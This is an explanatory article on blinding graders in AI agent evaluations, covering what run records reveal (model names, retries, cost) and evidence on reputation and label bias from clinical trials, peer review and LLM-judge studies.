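# Blinding graders to the identity, retry history and runtime data of the AI system they grade

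## What a grader sees and what blinding hides

In AI evaluation, blinding means hiding facts from a grader that could change the grade but have no bearing on the quality of the work. The practice is most familiar from clinical trials, where the researchers who measure patients' outcomes often do not know which treatment each patient received. It matters for AI because developers now test their systems on long, open-ended tasks, such as writing a report, that cannot be fully graded with an answer key. A person or another AI model has to judge the result, and the grader's files may well include the system's name, a history of its failed attempts and the cost of the run.

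Most of the systems being graded are agents. An agent is a language model (a program that generates text) connected to software that lets it open files, run code, look at the results and continue for many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this software an "agent harness" and notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The executor, the system whose work is graded, is therefore the model and its harness. The grader is the person or model that scores the work.

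### One task from request to grade

Suppose an analyst at a wholesale firm uploads a spreadsheet of orders from four sales regions. She asks an agent which region's sales fell most between the first and second quarters, and by how much. She wants a one-page report and a chart. The agent's software passes the job to its usual model, a fictional one called Alder.

Alder opens the file and starts adding up orders, but after three minutes the company that hosts the model returns a server error and the attempt fails. The software starts the task again. This time Alder finishes, and an automatic check compares the regional totals in the report with the grand total in the spreadsheet. Alder dropped every row with an empty discount column, so the totals do not match and the check rejects the report. The software then gives the task to a cheaper backup model, Birch, along with the error message from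 the check. Birch rebuilds the totals, the check accepts them, and the analyst receives her report and chart, which show that sales fell most in the North, by 12.4 percent.

| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Alder | Alder | Birch |
| Ending | Server error at the provider | Totals check failed | Totals check passed |
| Time | 3 min 10 s | 7 min 25 s | 5 min 5 s |
| Tokens | 61,000 | 148,000 | 96,000 |
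| Cost | $0.34 | $0.83 | $0.21 |

In total, the job took 15 minutes and 40 seconds, cost $1.38 and used 305,000 tokens, the word fragments providers count to measure what a model reads and writes.

A retry is a further attempt at the same task after an error or a rejected result. A fallback hands the task to another model or method when the first one fails or declines. Both differ from the repeated trials that evaluators run on purpose. Anthropic runs several trials of each task because a model's output varies from one run to the next, and every trial counts towards the result. With a retry, the user receives only the last attempt, and the earlier ones stay in the log.

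That log is the run record, which contains everything the software stored while the executor worked, including messages, tool calls, errors, attempts, times and costs. For example, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a set of common field names for logging calls to models, has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded, as well as fields for the provider, the type of any error, and the number of tokens in and out. Message text is opt-in, so a log that keeps to the defaults consists almost entirely of facts about the run rather than the work itself.

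Most of the spreadsheet record falls into three groups:

- **Identity.** The names Alder and Birch, the companies that host them, and the name and version of the harness. The author field in the properties of the report file, where the software entered "Birch", also belongs here.
- **Retry and fallback history.** The server error, the failed totals check, the error message that went to Birch, and the switch of models.
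- **Telemetry.** Measurements of the run itself: time, tokens, cost, number of steps and error counts.

The groups overlap. Dividing cost by tokens gives about $5.60 per million tokens for Alder and about $2.20 for Birch, so a grader who sees both figures for the three attempts can tell that the model changed, even with both names deleted. The code that Birch ran and the intermediate tables it produced belong to none of the groups. A grader would look at them to check whether the 12.4 percent came from the data.

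The packet is the part of the task, the work and the run record that the grader gets. Someone has to choose what goes in it, even if only by default. *AEVAL* (2026), which describes a method for testing agents' skills, specifies the grader's material as a set, {*x*, *τ*, *O*, *A*}: the test prompt *x*, the execution transcript *τ*, the output files *O*, and the assertions *A* that the evaluators wrote before any output existed. Writing the set down makes its contents easy to question. For the spreadsheet task, a complete transcript *τ* would include the server error, the failed check and the names of both models, whether or not anyone meant these as evidence.

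### How a language model grades

Anthropic distinguishes between code, model and human graders. The totals check in the spreadsheet case is code that never reads the model's name, so the name cannot affect its result. But such code cannot assess whether the report is clear or whether the chart would help the analyst. That takes a person or an LLM judge, which is a large language model used as a grader.

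Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, define the procedure in one line:

*E* ← *P*(*x* ⊕ *C*)

Here *x* is the material to evaluate and *C* is the context around it, usually a prompt template with instructions. ⊕ combines the two into one input, *P* is the probability function of the language model, which generates its answer piece by piece, and *E* is the resulting evaluation. A sentence about who did the work becomes part of the same input as the work, and the grade depends on the whole input. An instruction to ignore that sentence only adds text to *C* and leaves the sentence in the input.

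The template has blanks that software fills in. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, the judge's template has five: the names of the delivered files, the location of the agent's final message, the task prompt, the rubric, and a warning if the agent delivered no file. The rubric lists the grading criteria, each with an integer weight, and the judge must enter a verdict on every criterion before the session closes. None of the five blanks is for a model name, an attempt count or a cost, although the agent could mention any of these in its final message.

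A rubric for the spreadsheet task might give 4 points for naming the right region, 3 for stating the fall to within a tenth of a percentage point, 2 for a chart that shows all four regions with labelled axes, and 1 for keeping to one page. If Birch's report is correct but runs to a second page, it earns 9 out of 10. Instructions to the judge can narrow each verdict further. Under the judge prompt in *WorkGenesis* (2026), for example, the judge must assess one rubric item at a time, count an item as satisfied only if it earns full credit, and draw only conclusions that the supplied materials support.

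Instead of working through a list, some judges give a single overall score, such as 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, and others answer a yes-or-no question. In a pairwise choice, the judge reads two reports on the same spreadsheet and picks the better one. Gu and colleagues describe versions that allow ties, including one that distinguishes a tie between two good answers from a tie between two bad ones. When a correct answer exists, evaluators can put it in the judge's prompt. The judge in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) receives the question, the correct answer with its acceptable aliases, and the agent's final message, which it labels "correct", "incorrect" or "no choice".

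### What blinding means

*Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues, 2021) defines blinding as withholding information that could influence a study's results from one or more of the parties involved. This is too broad for grading, because the quality of the report also influences its grade, and nobody wants to hide that. The definition at the start therefore limits blinding to removing facts that could shift the grade without bearing on the quality being graded.

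What counts as "the quality in question" depends on what the person asking wants to know. The two failed attempts are irrelevant to whether the analyst's report is right, but hiding them would be a mistake if her manager wants to know whether the agent can work unattended, because they are the evidence for judging that.

The evaluator keeps a key that links each anonymous packet to its run, and uses it to recover the hidden information once the grades are in. *SGHA* (2026), which compares methods for finding research problems, follows this order with its five LLM judges.

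For the analyst's question, the two packets would look like this:

| Item | Full packet | Blinded packet |
|---|---|---|
| Request, spreadsheet, rubric | Complete | Complete |
| Executor | Alder, then Birch; harness name and version | "Run 4F2" |
| Report | report_attempt3.docx, author field "Birch" | report.docx, author field empty |
| Chart | Complete | Complete |
| Final message | "The earlier version left out rows with no discount, so I rebuilt the totals. The North fell most, by 12.4 percent." | "The North fell most, by 12.4 percent." |
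| Calculations | Code and tables from all three attempts | Code and tables behind the delivered report |
| Attempts | Server error, failed check, switch to backup model | Absent |
| Telemetry | 15 min 40 s, 305,000 tokens, $1.38 | Absent |

The opening sentence of the final message has to be removed because it reveals that there was an earlier version. This also removes a useful fact about how the agent treated rows with no discount, which the grader of the blinded packet then has to recover from the code.

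Blinding also comes in degrees. An evaluator can hide the names of the models but leave the errors in, as Brueckner, Patel and colleagues did in *K-Bench* (2026), so the word "blinded" alone doesn't specify what was hidden from a grader. Clinical researchers had the same problem with the term "double-blind". Monaghan and colleagues cite a survey in which trial authors gave 15 different working definitions of it. Under the 2010 CONSORT guidelines for reporting trials, researchers should drop the term and state who was unaware of what.

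The grader's nearest counterpart in a clinical trial is the outcome assessor, the person who measures how the patients did. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, notes that researchers can often blind outcome assessors even when obvious differences between treatments make it impossible to blind patients and carers. The grader of an AI system can usually be blinded too, because it takes no part in the run and sees the work only through the packet.

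### Four practices that resemble blinding

Evaluators often choose a grader from a different model family than the executor to avoid self-preference, the tendency of an LLM judge to grade its own model's work higher than other graders do. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) gives this reason for using judge models that had no part in producing the answers. Changing the grader doesn't remove anything from the packet, so a judge from a third family that finds "Birch" in the file properties is not blind, and it can still read about the retries and what the run cost.

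Randomising the order of candidates counters a judge's bias towards whichever answer comes first or last. It hides information about the answers only when one system would otherwise always come first, so that its position would identify it. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a comparison of products that look up documents to answer questions, showed its judges only anonymous IDs for the products, shuffled the order of the questions, and used three judges from three model families. Of these measures, only the anonymous IDs are blinding. They were still needed with a mixed panel, because every judge shared a model family with one of the products.

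Withholding the answer key hides information from the executor rather than the grader. *CraftBench-UE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents in the Unreal game engine, withholds its reference solutions and the source code of its tests while the agent works, so that the agent can't copy the solution. It restores both for grading, since the grader is supposed to have the key.

Hiding a model's written reasoning from graders during training is meant to keep the model from learning to disguise that reasoning, not to make grades fairer.

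### The four premises

The case for hiding a given fact from a grader rests on four premises, and it needs all of them:

1. Knowing the fact changes the grades that graders give to identical work.
2. Nothing in the work warrants the change.
3. The grader does not need the fact to answer the question at hand.
4. Hiding the fact succeeds, in that the grader cannot work it out from the rest of the packet.

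Clinical researchers will recognise the last two. Monaghan and colleagues let investigators invent their own blinding techniques, provided the technique conceals the information and does not impair the accurate assessment of outcomes. *Guidelines for reporting embedded recruitment trials* adds that hiding a treatment's name is not enough to conceal it, since a drug's appearance can be a clue to its identity. The equivalent in a packet is an indirect cue, which is anything that lets a grader infer a withheld fact. Birch's remark about an earlier version would be one if it stayed in after the list of attempts was removed.

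An evaluator has to check the premises separately for each fact. In the spreadsheet case, a grader does not seem to need the name Birch to decide whether sales in the North fell by 12.4 percent. Retry history is less clear-cut. *AEVAL* fails any assertion that an agent satisfied only by correcting its own first attempt, and a grader could not apply that rule without seeing the first attempt. A grader needs to know the cost to judge whether the report was worth $1.38, but not to judge whether it is correct. An evaluator can settle these points by reading the question carefully, but it takes tests on actual graders to find out whether a model's name affects grades at all and whether graders can still guess the name once it is removed.

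## Why knowing the source can distort a grade

Suppose several graders read a report on regional sales with no name on it and give it an average of 7 out of 10. Another group reads the same report with the AI system's name, "Birch", at the top and gives it an average of 6.6. If chance does not explain the difference, the name has lowered the grade of identical work, which is a reason to blind graders. If the two averages had matched, hiding the name would have made no difference.

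A change in the grade is a distortion only if nothing in the work justifies it. Both files had the same figures, chart and wording, so the grade changed because of what the graders believed about Birch. The case for blinding also depends on graders being able to grade the work without knowing the name and being unable to guess it. If they recognise Birch from its phrasing, their grades still depend on the name, and the evaluator may report those grades as blind.

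Of these claims, the one most open to attack is that nothing warrants the change.

### Reputation as evidence

A system's record is evidence about the quality of its work. If Alder's past reports deserved about 8 out of 10 and Birch's about 6, a new report from Alder is more likely to be good, even before anyone reads it. The grader can also make mistakes, such as overlooking a wrong row in a table or taking a confident tone for sound analysis. According to the objection, blinding therefore discards evidence that a rational grader should combine with her own reading, just as a doctor uses a patient's history to interpret an ambiguous scan.

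The combination has a standard form:

grade = *w* × observed quality + (1 − *w*) × expected quality of the source

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. Its best value depends on the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of the source's work from piece to piece, *V*, and the variance of the grader's reading errors, *E*. If the work and the errors both follow a bell curve and are independent, the best weight is *w* = *V* / (*V* + *E*). With *V* = 1.5 and *E* = 1, *w* is 0.6.

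Now take one report from each model, and let the grader observe a quality of 7 in both.

- Alder: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.4
- Birch: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.6

If the reputations are accurate, these are better estimates of the two individual reports than 7 and 7. A grader who writes down only what she observes has an average squared error of 1, the variance of her reading errors. Combining what she observes with the system's reputation reduces this error to *VE* / (*V* + *E*), which is 0.6.

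So the objection holds when someone has to make one decision about one piece of work. The analyst is in that position if she gets Birch's report at five o'clock and her manager wants it at six. She has no other system to treat fairly, so she needs only the best available guess at whether this report is sound. She might recompute one region by hand if the estimate is 6.6, but not if it is 7.4.

### What reputation does to a comparison

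An evaluation usually has a different purpose, which is to measure how well each system performs over a set of tasks. Suppose Birch has improved since it earned its reputation, Alder has become slightly worse, and both now produce work that deserves 7 on average. The grader still expects 8 from Alder and 6 from Birch.

Her reading errors are sometimes too generous and sometimes too harsh, so they average out over many tasks. Her expectations do not, because they push every Alder grade up and every Birch grade down. The average gap between the two systems is:

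gap in grades = *w* × true gap + (1 − *w*) × gap in expectations

The true gap is 0 and the gap in expectations is 2, which leaves 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The number of tasks appears nowhere in the formula. It affects only the standard error, the typical distance between a measured gap and its long-run average. With the variances above and a separate set of tasks for each system, the figures are as follows:

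| Tasks per system | False gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.04 |

After 10 tasks a careful evaluator might still put the gap down to chance. After 1,000 it looks conclusive, and it is still false.

Expectations can reverse a ranking. If Birch's work is now better than Alder's by one point, the formula gives 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 in Alder's favour. At this weight, the worse system gets the higher grade whenever its advantage in reputation is more than 1.5 times its true deficit in quality.

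When the reputations are accurate, the formula returns the true gap, but then the evaluation was unnecessary. Developers test systems because models change and because a reputation earned on one kind of task may not carry over to another. If the grades already include a system's reputation, the evaluation is a poor test of whether that reputation is deserved.

The constant gap of 0.8 applies to graders who learn little about a system from one packet to the next. An LLM judge that grades each packet in a fresh session carries nothing over, and a human expert may grade only a handful of packets from each system. A rational grader who did carry over what she learned would stop expecting a 6 after fifty Birch reports that looked like a 7, and the gap would close.

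Blinding also preserves the evidence in a reputation. The evaluator keeps the key that matches packets to systems, so anyone can later combine a blind grade with a system's record, using a weight that everyone can see. Removing the influence of reputation from an unblinded grade is much harder, because graders do not record how much weight they gave it. A grade of 7.4 might come from an observed 7 and an expected 8, or from an observed 7.4 and no expectation. Monaghan and colleagues similarly warn clinical researchers that no method of analysis can reliably correct the bias that a lack of blinding introduces into a trial.

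### Which grades leave room for expectation

The lower the weight *w*, the more a grade needs protection. The automatic totals check never reads the name, so its *w* is 1. For a person checking whether the report names the North, *w* is close to 1. If she has to judge whether the report is clear or the analysis is competent, the evidence supports several answers, and her expectation can determine which one she chooses.

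Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) used a similar scale for clinical outcomes in a large study of blinding, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*. They scored each outcome from 1 to 3 according to how much it depended on the observer's judgment. The table pairs three of their examples with roughly comparable checks on the sales report.

| Subjectivity | Clinical outcome | Comparable check on the report |
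|---|---|---|
| Low | Heart rate | Does it name the North? |
| Medium | Infection of a surgical wound | Are the chart's labels adequate? |
| High | Score on a depression scale | Would it help the analyst? |

*Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, a review of 52 trials, calls ratings by an assessor arguably the most susceptible to assessor bias. All 18 of the trials that relied on such ratings reported blinding their assessors.

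Expertise does not obviously protect a grader from this bias. Many grades need an expert because the evidence is ambiguous, and an expert is likely to have firm views about who does good work. This bias requires both room for judgment and different expectations of different sources, so even a subjective grade is safe from it if the grader expects the same of every source. How often the two conditions occur together is an empirical question, which medical researchers have studied for longer than AI researchers have.

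### Two assessors, the same patients

The most direct evidence comes from trials in which two assessors judged the same outcome in the same patients, but only one assessor knew who had received the new treatment. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) gathered results from 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. The outcomes were yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether a wound had healed, and most were highly subjective.

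Each trial had two odds ratios, one based on blinded assessments and one on unblinded assessments. Each was the odds of failure among treated patients divided by the odds among controls, so a figure below 1 favours the treatment. The unblinded odds ratio divided by the blinded one averaged 0.64 across the trials, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96. Knowing the treatment therefore lowered the odds ratio by 36 percent on average, which made the treatment look more effective.

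In a hypothetical trial with 100 patients in each group, a blinded assessor records 40 failures among the treated patients and 50 among the controls, so the odds ratio is (40/60) / (50/50), or 0.67. The odds ratio would be 36 percent lower if an unblinded assessor recorded only 30 failures among the treated patients and the same 50 among the controls.

In the real trials, the unblinded assessors were more lenient than their blinded colleagues towards both groups. They recorded 18 percent fewer failures among the controls (563 against 686) and 35 percent fewer among the treated patients (421 against 649). A grader can therefore bias a comparison without being harsh to either side, by being more lenient to one than to the other.

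A high rate of agreement doesn't rule out bias either. In the 12 trials with data on individual agreement, blinded and unblinded assessors gave the same verdict for a median of 78 percent of patients. In the median trial, changing the verdicts on 3 percent of patients would have removed the bias. In one trial of a treatment for multiple sclerosis, changing the verdicts on two of the 140 patients would have been enough. Similarly, even if graders who see model names usually agree with graders who don't, bias could still put the wrong AI system in first place.

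Individual trials varied widely around this average. Their ratios ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and in 6 of the 21 the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones. In a trial that compared an oral drug for an eye infection with an intravenous version as the control, the bias apparently favoured the control. This is consistent with the weighted grade, where the direction of the bias depends on what the assessor expects and not on which treatment is new. Hróbjartsson and colleagues suspect that their sample mixes neutral assessors with strongly predisposed ones, and they advise against using 36 percent as a correction factor for other trials.

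One weakness of the design is that each of the 21 trials had at least one of the five possible confounders that the researchers had listed in advance. For instance, the unblinded assessor might be a different kind of professional from the blinded one, or might examine a wound directly while the blinded one worked from a photograph. These differences did not clearly affect the results. The pooled ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, which suggests that more subjective outcomes are distorted more, but the trend was not statistically significant.

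Hróbjartsson's group did a similar analysis in 2013 for outcomes on a measurement scale, which are closer to a grade out of 10. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016) report in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* that unblinded assessors in that analysis exaggerated the effect of treatment by 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40). If an evaluation's grades had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a bias of that size would be about a third of a point.

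### Different trials, no average effect

Moustgaard, Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared blinded trials with unblinded ones, rather than two kinds of assessor within the same trial. They looked for meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of several trials on one question) that included both types of trial, and checked whether the unblinded trials reported larger benefits. Their full dataset, MetaBLIND, contains 142 meta-analyses and 1,153 trials.

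For assessors of subjective outcomes, the researchers had 46 meta-analyses with 397 trials, about half of them blinded. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (95 percent interval 0.86 to 1.18), so on average there was no sign of exaggeration. The degree of subjectivity made no clear difference. The estimates for low, medium and high subjectivity were 0.94, 1.05 and 1.10, which is, if anything, the opposite of the trend the theory predicts. Adjusting separately for trial size, patient dropout and how trials concealed patient allocation did not materially change the result. The researchers wrote that the finding surprised them.

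Both results can be right because the studies compare different things. In the 2012 study, both assessors judged the same patients receiving the same treatment. MetaBLIND compared blinded trials with unblinded trials that had different patients, doctors and protocols, and any of these differences could offset the bias. The researchers give the example of trials that imitate everyday practice, with broad entry criteria and little control over whether patients take the medicine. Such trials may find smaller benefits and may also be less likely to use blinding. Suppose one of them would have an odds ratio of 0.80 with fair assessment, but its unblinded assessors multiply that by 0.875, so the published figure is 0.70. If a tightly controlled, blinded trial of the same drug also finds 0.70, comparing the two trials will not reveal the bias.

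Errors in classification would have a similar effect. If some "blinded" assessors had worked out who received the treatment, the two groups of trials were more alike than their labels suggest. Researchers sometimes check for this by asking assessors to guess who was treated. The choice of material may also matter, since researchers may be more willing to pool blinded and unblinded trials in a meta-analysis when the results look similar.

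MetaBLIND may also be closer to the truth for medicine as a whole. Trials with two sets of assessors are rare, and nobody knows how typical they are. If most assessors in ordinary trials have no strong expectations, the average bias could be small while a minority of trials are badly biased. The two confidence intervals overlap slightly, so an exaggeration of between 4 and 14 percent is compatible with both.

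Later work has not settled the matter. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a systematic review, combined 12 studies that made comparisons between trials with yes-or-no outcomes, covering 1,579 trials in all. It concluded with low certainty that trials without blinded assessors may overestimate benefits. From comparisons within the same trial, it concluded with moderate certainty that a lack of assessor blinding probably does lead to overestimates. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found a ratio of 1.00 for the blinding of assessors, meaning no average difference, with an interval of 0.94 to 1.07. That interval is too narrow to dismiss the result as imprecise, and the result was almost the same for subjective outcomes. But the paper concerns the side effects of medicines, and assessors may have different expectations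 about those than about benefits.

The dispute is therefore about how common the bias is and what conditions produce it. Moustgaard and colleagues accept that comparisons within trials provide strong evidence of considerable bias in some settings, but say it is unclear what those settings have in common. They recommend that trials keep blinding where feasible. For someone choosing a grader for an AI system, the average across medicine matters less than how that particular grader behaves. Comparisons within trials are the better model for testing this because they hold the work constant. Researchers have tested LLM judges this way by changing the model name on a fixed answer.

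### Reviewers who know the authors

Peer review is closer to AI grading than a clinical trial is, since an expert reads a piece of work and gives it a score. *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment run in 2017 by the organisers of WSDM, a selective computer science conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the programme committee into two equal groups, and only one group could see the authors' names and institutions. The papers themselves carried no names, so that group saw the names only in the reviewing system. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, although 47 papers ended up with only three reviews.

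The analysis resembles the weighted grade. For each paper, the researchers used the scores of the two blinded reviewers as a measure of its quality. They then asked whether the authors' status helped to predict a positive recommendation from a reviewer who knew the names, over and above that measure. It did:

| Author or institution | Odds of a positive review multiplied by | Equivalent rise in blinded quality score |
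|---|---|---|
| Famous author | 1.63 | 0.61 standard deviations |
| Top university | 1.58 | 0.57 standard deviations |
| Top company | 2.10 | 0.92 standard deviations |

For a paper with a 20 percent chance of a positive review, a multiplier of 2.10 raises the chance to about 34 percent. Reviewers who knew the names favoured different papers from those who did not, but the average scores of the two groups did not differ significantly.

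These figures probably overstate how much the authors' names affected the grades. Reviewers first bid for the papers they wanted to read. Those who could see the authors bid more often for papers from top universities and companies, so reviewers already interested in a group's work were more likely to receive it. The blinded quality score is also a rough measure, as the correlation between two blinded reviewers of the same paper was only 0.38. If famous authors do write better papers, two blinded reviewers will miss part of the difference, and the estimated effect of fame can then include real quality that an unblinded reviewer noticed, as well as prejudice.

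An experiment by Okike and colleagues avoids this difficulty because every reviewer read the same paper. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, the longer preprint of the WSDM study, describes how they wrote a fictitious study and named two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. An orthopaedics journal helped them obtain reviews from 119 people, and those who saw the names were significantly more favourable than those who did not. The experiment used an artificial submission in a single field, which limits how far the result applies. The better-known experiment in which researchers resubmitted published papers under invented names has the same limits.

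Other experiments had more mixed results. The preprint also describes Rebecca Blank's study of 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review*, where showing the authors' names helped authors at mid-ranked institutions but made no significant difference to those at the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, found that reviewers who knew the names favoured papers with more senior coauthors. Only 40 percent of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems, but the researchers attribute part of that difference to noise in the reviewing.

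Critics of anonymous review raise a practical version of the objection about evidence. They argue, as Tomkins and colleagues report, that without names reviewers may struggle to judge a paper in the light of the group's wider research or to notice a conflict of interest. A conference has some reason to use an author's record if it wants to predict which papers will prove important, but not if it promises to judge each paper on its merits, in which case an unknown author with the same paper should have the same chance.

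Blinding can also appear to make grading worse, because reviewers may agree less. Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) summarises research in which hiding the authors reduced prestige bias less than the researchers had hoped, while reviewers' ratings of the same paper varied significantly more. The weighted grade offers an explanation. Two graders who both expect an 8 from Alder each add 0.4 × 8 to their grade, which draws their grades together whether or not the report deserves it. Hiding the name removes that part of the agreement and leaves only their agreement about the work. An evaluator who chooses between packet designs by how closely graders agree would therefore tend to favour the one that includes the names.

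## Model names and authorship labels

Newer models have since replaced the LLM judges used in the first experiments that presented the same work under different names. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, had 16 language models judge one another's answers to 50 questions, sometimes under aliases such as "System Star" and sometimes under the models' real names. They used "compassion fade", psychologists' term for the way empathy shrinks as the number of identifiable people grows, to mean simply any difference between the verdicts under aliases and those under real names.

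Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, measured compassion fade in six judges with 439 pairs of answers. Each judge picked the better answer in every pair, then judged the pairs two more times, once unchanged and once with well-known model names attached to the answers.

| Judge | Same verdict with nothing changed | Same verdict with names attached |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 86.2% |
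| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 86.8% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 83.5% |
| Claude-3.5 | 91.5% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2 | 90.4% | 87.7% |

The judges changed about one verdict in ten even when nobody had altered anything, so the figure of about one in seven in the right-hand column overstates the effect of names. The extra changes range from none for GPT-4-Turbo to just under 6 percentage points for GPT-4o. The figures also leave out the direction of the changes, so they cannot show which names helped or hurt.

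### Famous names on other models' work

Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) examined the direction of label bias in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. The same three models then judged all 30 posts with no names, with the correct names, and with two sets of false names. In one false set, ChatGPT's posts carried the name Gemini, Gemini's carried Claude, and Claude's carried ChatGPT. The judges voted for the best post on each title and scored every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

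The table shows how often each judge voted for the posts that its own model had written.

| Judge | No name | Correct name | False name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 44.7% | 25.8% as "Gemini" |
| Claude | 46.7% | 60.0% | 54.2% as "ChatGPT", 18.5% as "Gemini" |
| Gemini | 45.3% | 11.3% | 51.4% as "Claude" |

Gemini chose its own posts almost half the time when they had no name, about one time in nine when they had the right name, and more than half the time when they had Claude's name. The other judges responded to the two names in the same way as Gemini did. When the posts had the correct names, every judge gave Claude's posts between 54 and 60 percent of its votes, while ChatGPT gave Gemini's posts 1.3 percent and Claude gave them none.

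Under the first set of false names, Claude gave 54 percent of its votes to posts labelled as ChatGPT's, and Gemini gave 51 percent to posts labelled as Claude's. These figures do not support Saraf and colleagues' claim that the judges consistently favoured work they believed to be their own. A good reputation for Claude and a bad one for Gemini would fit the votes better.

The experiment was small, with ten titles, and the paper reports no significance tests. All three names changed at once, and each judge's votes add up to 100 percent, so one set of posts may have gained votes partly because a name hurt another set. The scores changed much less than the votes did, by at most 12 percentage points, or 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. Informativeness scores changed most, and conciseness scores hardly changed. A small change in score can reverse a vote. For example, if two posts deserve 8.0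 and 7.9, a name that adds 0.2 to the second post's score makes it the winner.

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested newer judges on human writing and found smaller effects and no such pattern. He took four texts of his own, including an overview of junior chess in Wales and a sample exam answer, and changed only the filename, for instance from "Document.md" to "Document_from_Claude.md". Three judges scored each combination of text and filename 152 times for writing quality, on a scale from 0 to 10. The first column of figures below compares filenames that name an AI model with filenames that name Popov or nobody. The second compares filenames that name the judge's own model family with filenames that name its two rivals.

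| Judge | AI name against human or no name | Own family's name against rivals' names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.12 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.20 | +0.05 |

The effects on single texts were larger than these averages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher under Claude's name than under a rival's, but it scored an extract from a book 0.56 points lower. Such shifts partly cancel out over a large set of tasks, so an average close to zero does not rule them out, and they still matter to someone who needs a fair grade for one document. With only four texts, Popov could not establish which features of a text made a name raise or lower its score.

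How the name reached the judge also seems to matter. In a small side test on the exam answer, Claude's name raised the average score from 3.56 to 4.25 when the filename was in the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when the judge opened an uploaded file. The software around the judge also differed between the two runs, so the upload may not be the cause. Even so, an evaluator who has measured the effect of a name in one setup has little reason to expect the same effect in another.

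### "Your own selection"

Real model names mix two possible influences: the model's reputation and, when a model such as Gemini judges work labeled with its own name, the implication that the work is the judge's own. Blog posts add a further complication because each is written in its author's style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, designed an experiment that used neither model names nor writing styles.

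The experiment used a pool of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style for a story. Ten models each picked the 20 sentences they considered most useful for a single story, and each did this 30 times. This produced 300 selections that contained no model-written text. The same ten models then graded the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (whether the parts depend on one another) and "tellability" (whether the story would have a point worth telling).

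In the first round the judges had no information about the source. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average than other models' selections, and Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points. But nearly every other judge also gave Kimi's selections high grades, so they may simply have been good. To separate quality from self-preference, Chae's team fitted a statistical model of this form:

score = baseline + *b* × own + judge + selector + selection

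Here "own" is 1 if the judge made the selection itself and 0 otherwise. The last three terms adjust for strict or lenient judges, for models that select well or badly, and for repeated grades of the same selection. *b* is then the number of extra points a judge gives its own work. It was 0.18 with all ten judges and 0.003 when two of them were excluded. Those two had put at least 81 percent of their grades on two adjacent values, so they hardly distinguished one selection from another.

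Chae and colleagues conclude that self-preference disappears under blind grading once quality and severity are taken into account, but their robustness check makes this a little less certain. When they kept all ten judges and let *b* vary by judge, the average was still 0.18, with a 95 percent interval of −0.08 to 0.44. That interval includes zero, but also an effect as large as the one the labels produced in the second round.

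The selections retained traces of their source. A simple program compared each selection with the other 299, found the five most similar and used them to guess which model had made it. It was right 50.7 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance. It identified all 30 of GPT-5.5's selections but only 3 of Mistral Large 3's. Nobody asked the judges to guess, and they may have been unable to see a pattern that the program found by comparing all 300 selections.

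For the second round, the researchers gave each judge 40 pairs, made up of one of its own selections and one from another model. They chose pairs that the judge had graded almost equally in the blind round, within 0.25 points on average and within 1 point on each of the four criteria. The judge then graded every selection separately, sometimes with the words "your own selection" and sometimes with a statement that it came from "another language model". Each description was true for half of the selections and false for the other half. Crossing the true source with the stated source gives four average grades:

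| True source | Stated source: the judge itself | Stated source: another model |
|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Grades differ by at most 0.02 points down a column, largely because the researchers matched the pairs on quality. Across a row, they differ by more than 0.4 points. The shift across a row was 0.29 for coherence, 0.32 for tellability, 0.53 for originality and 0.57 for dimensionality. The judges saw identical material each time, so only the label can explain the difference.

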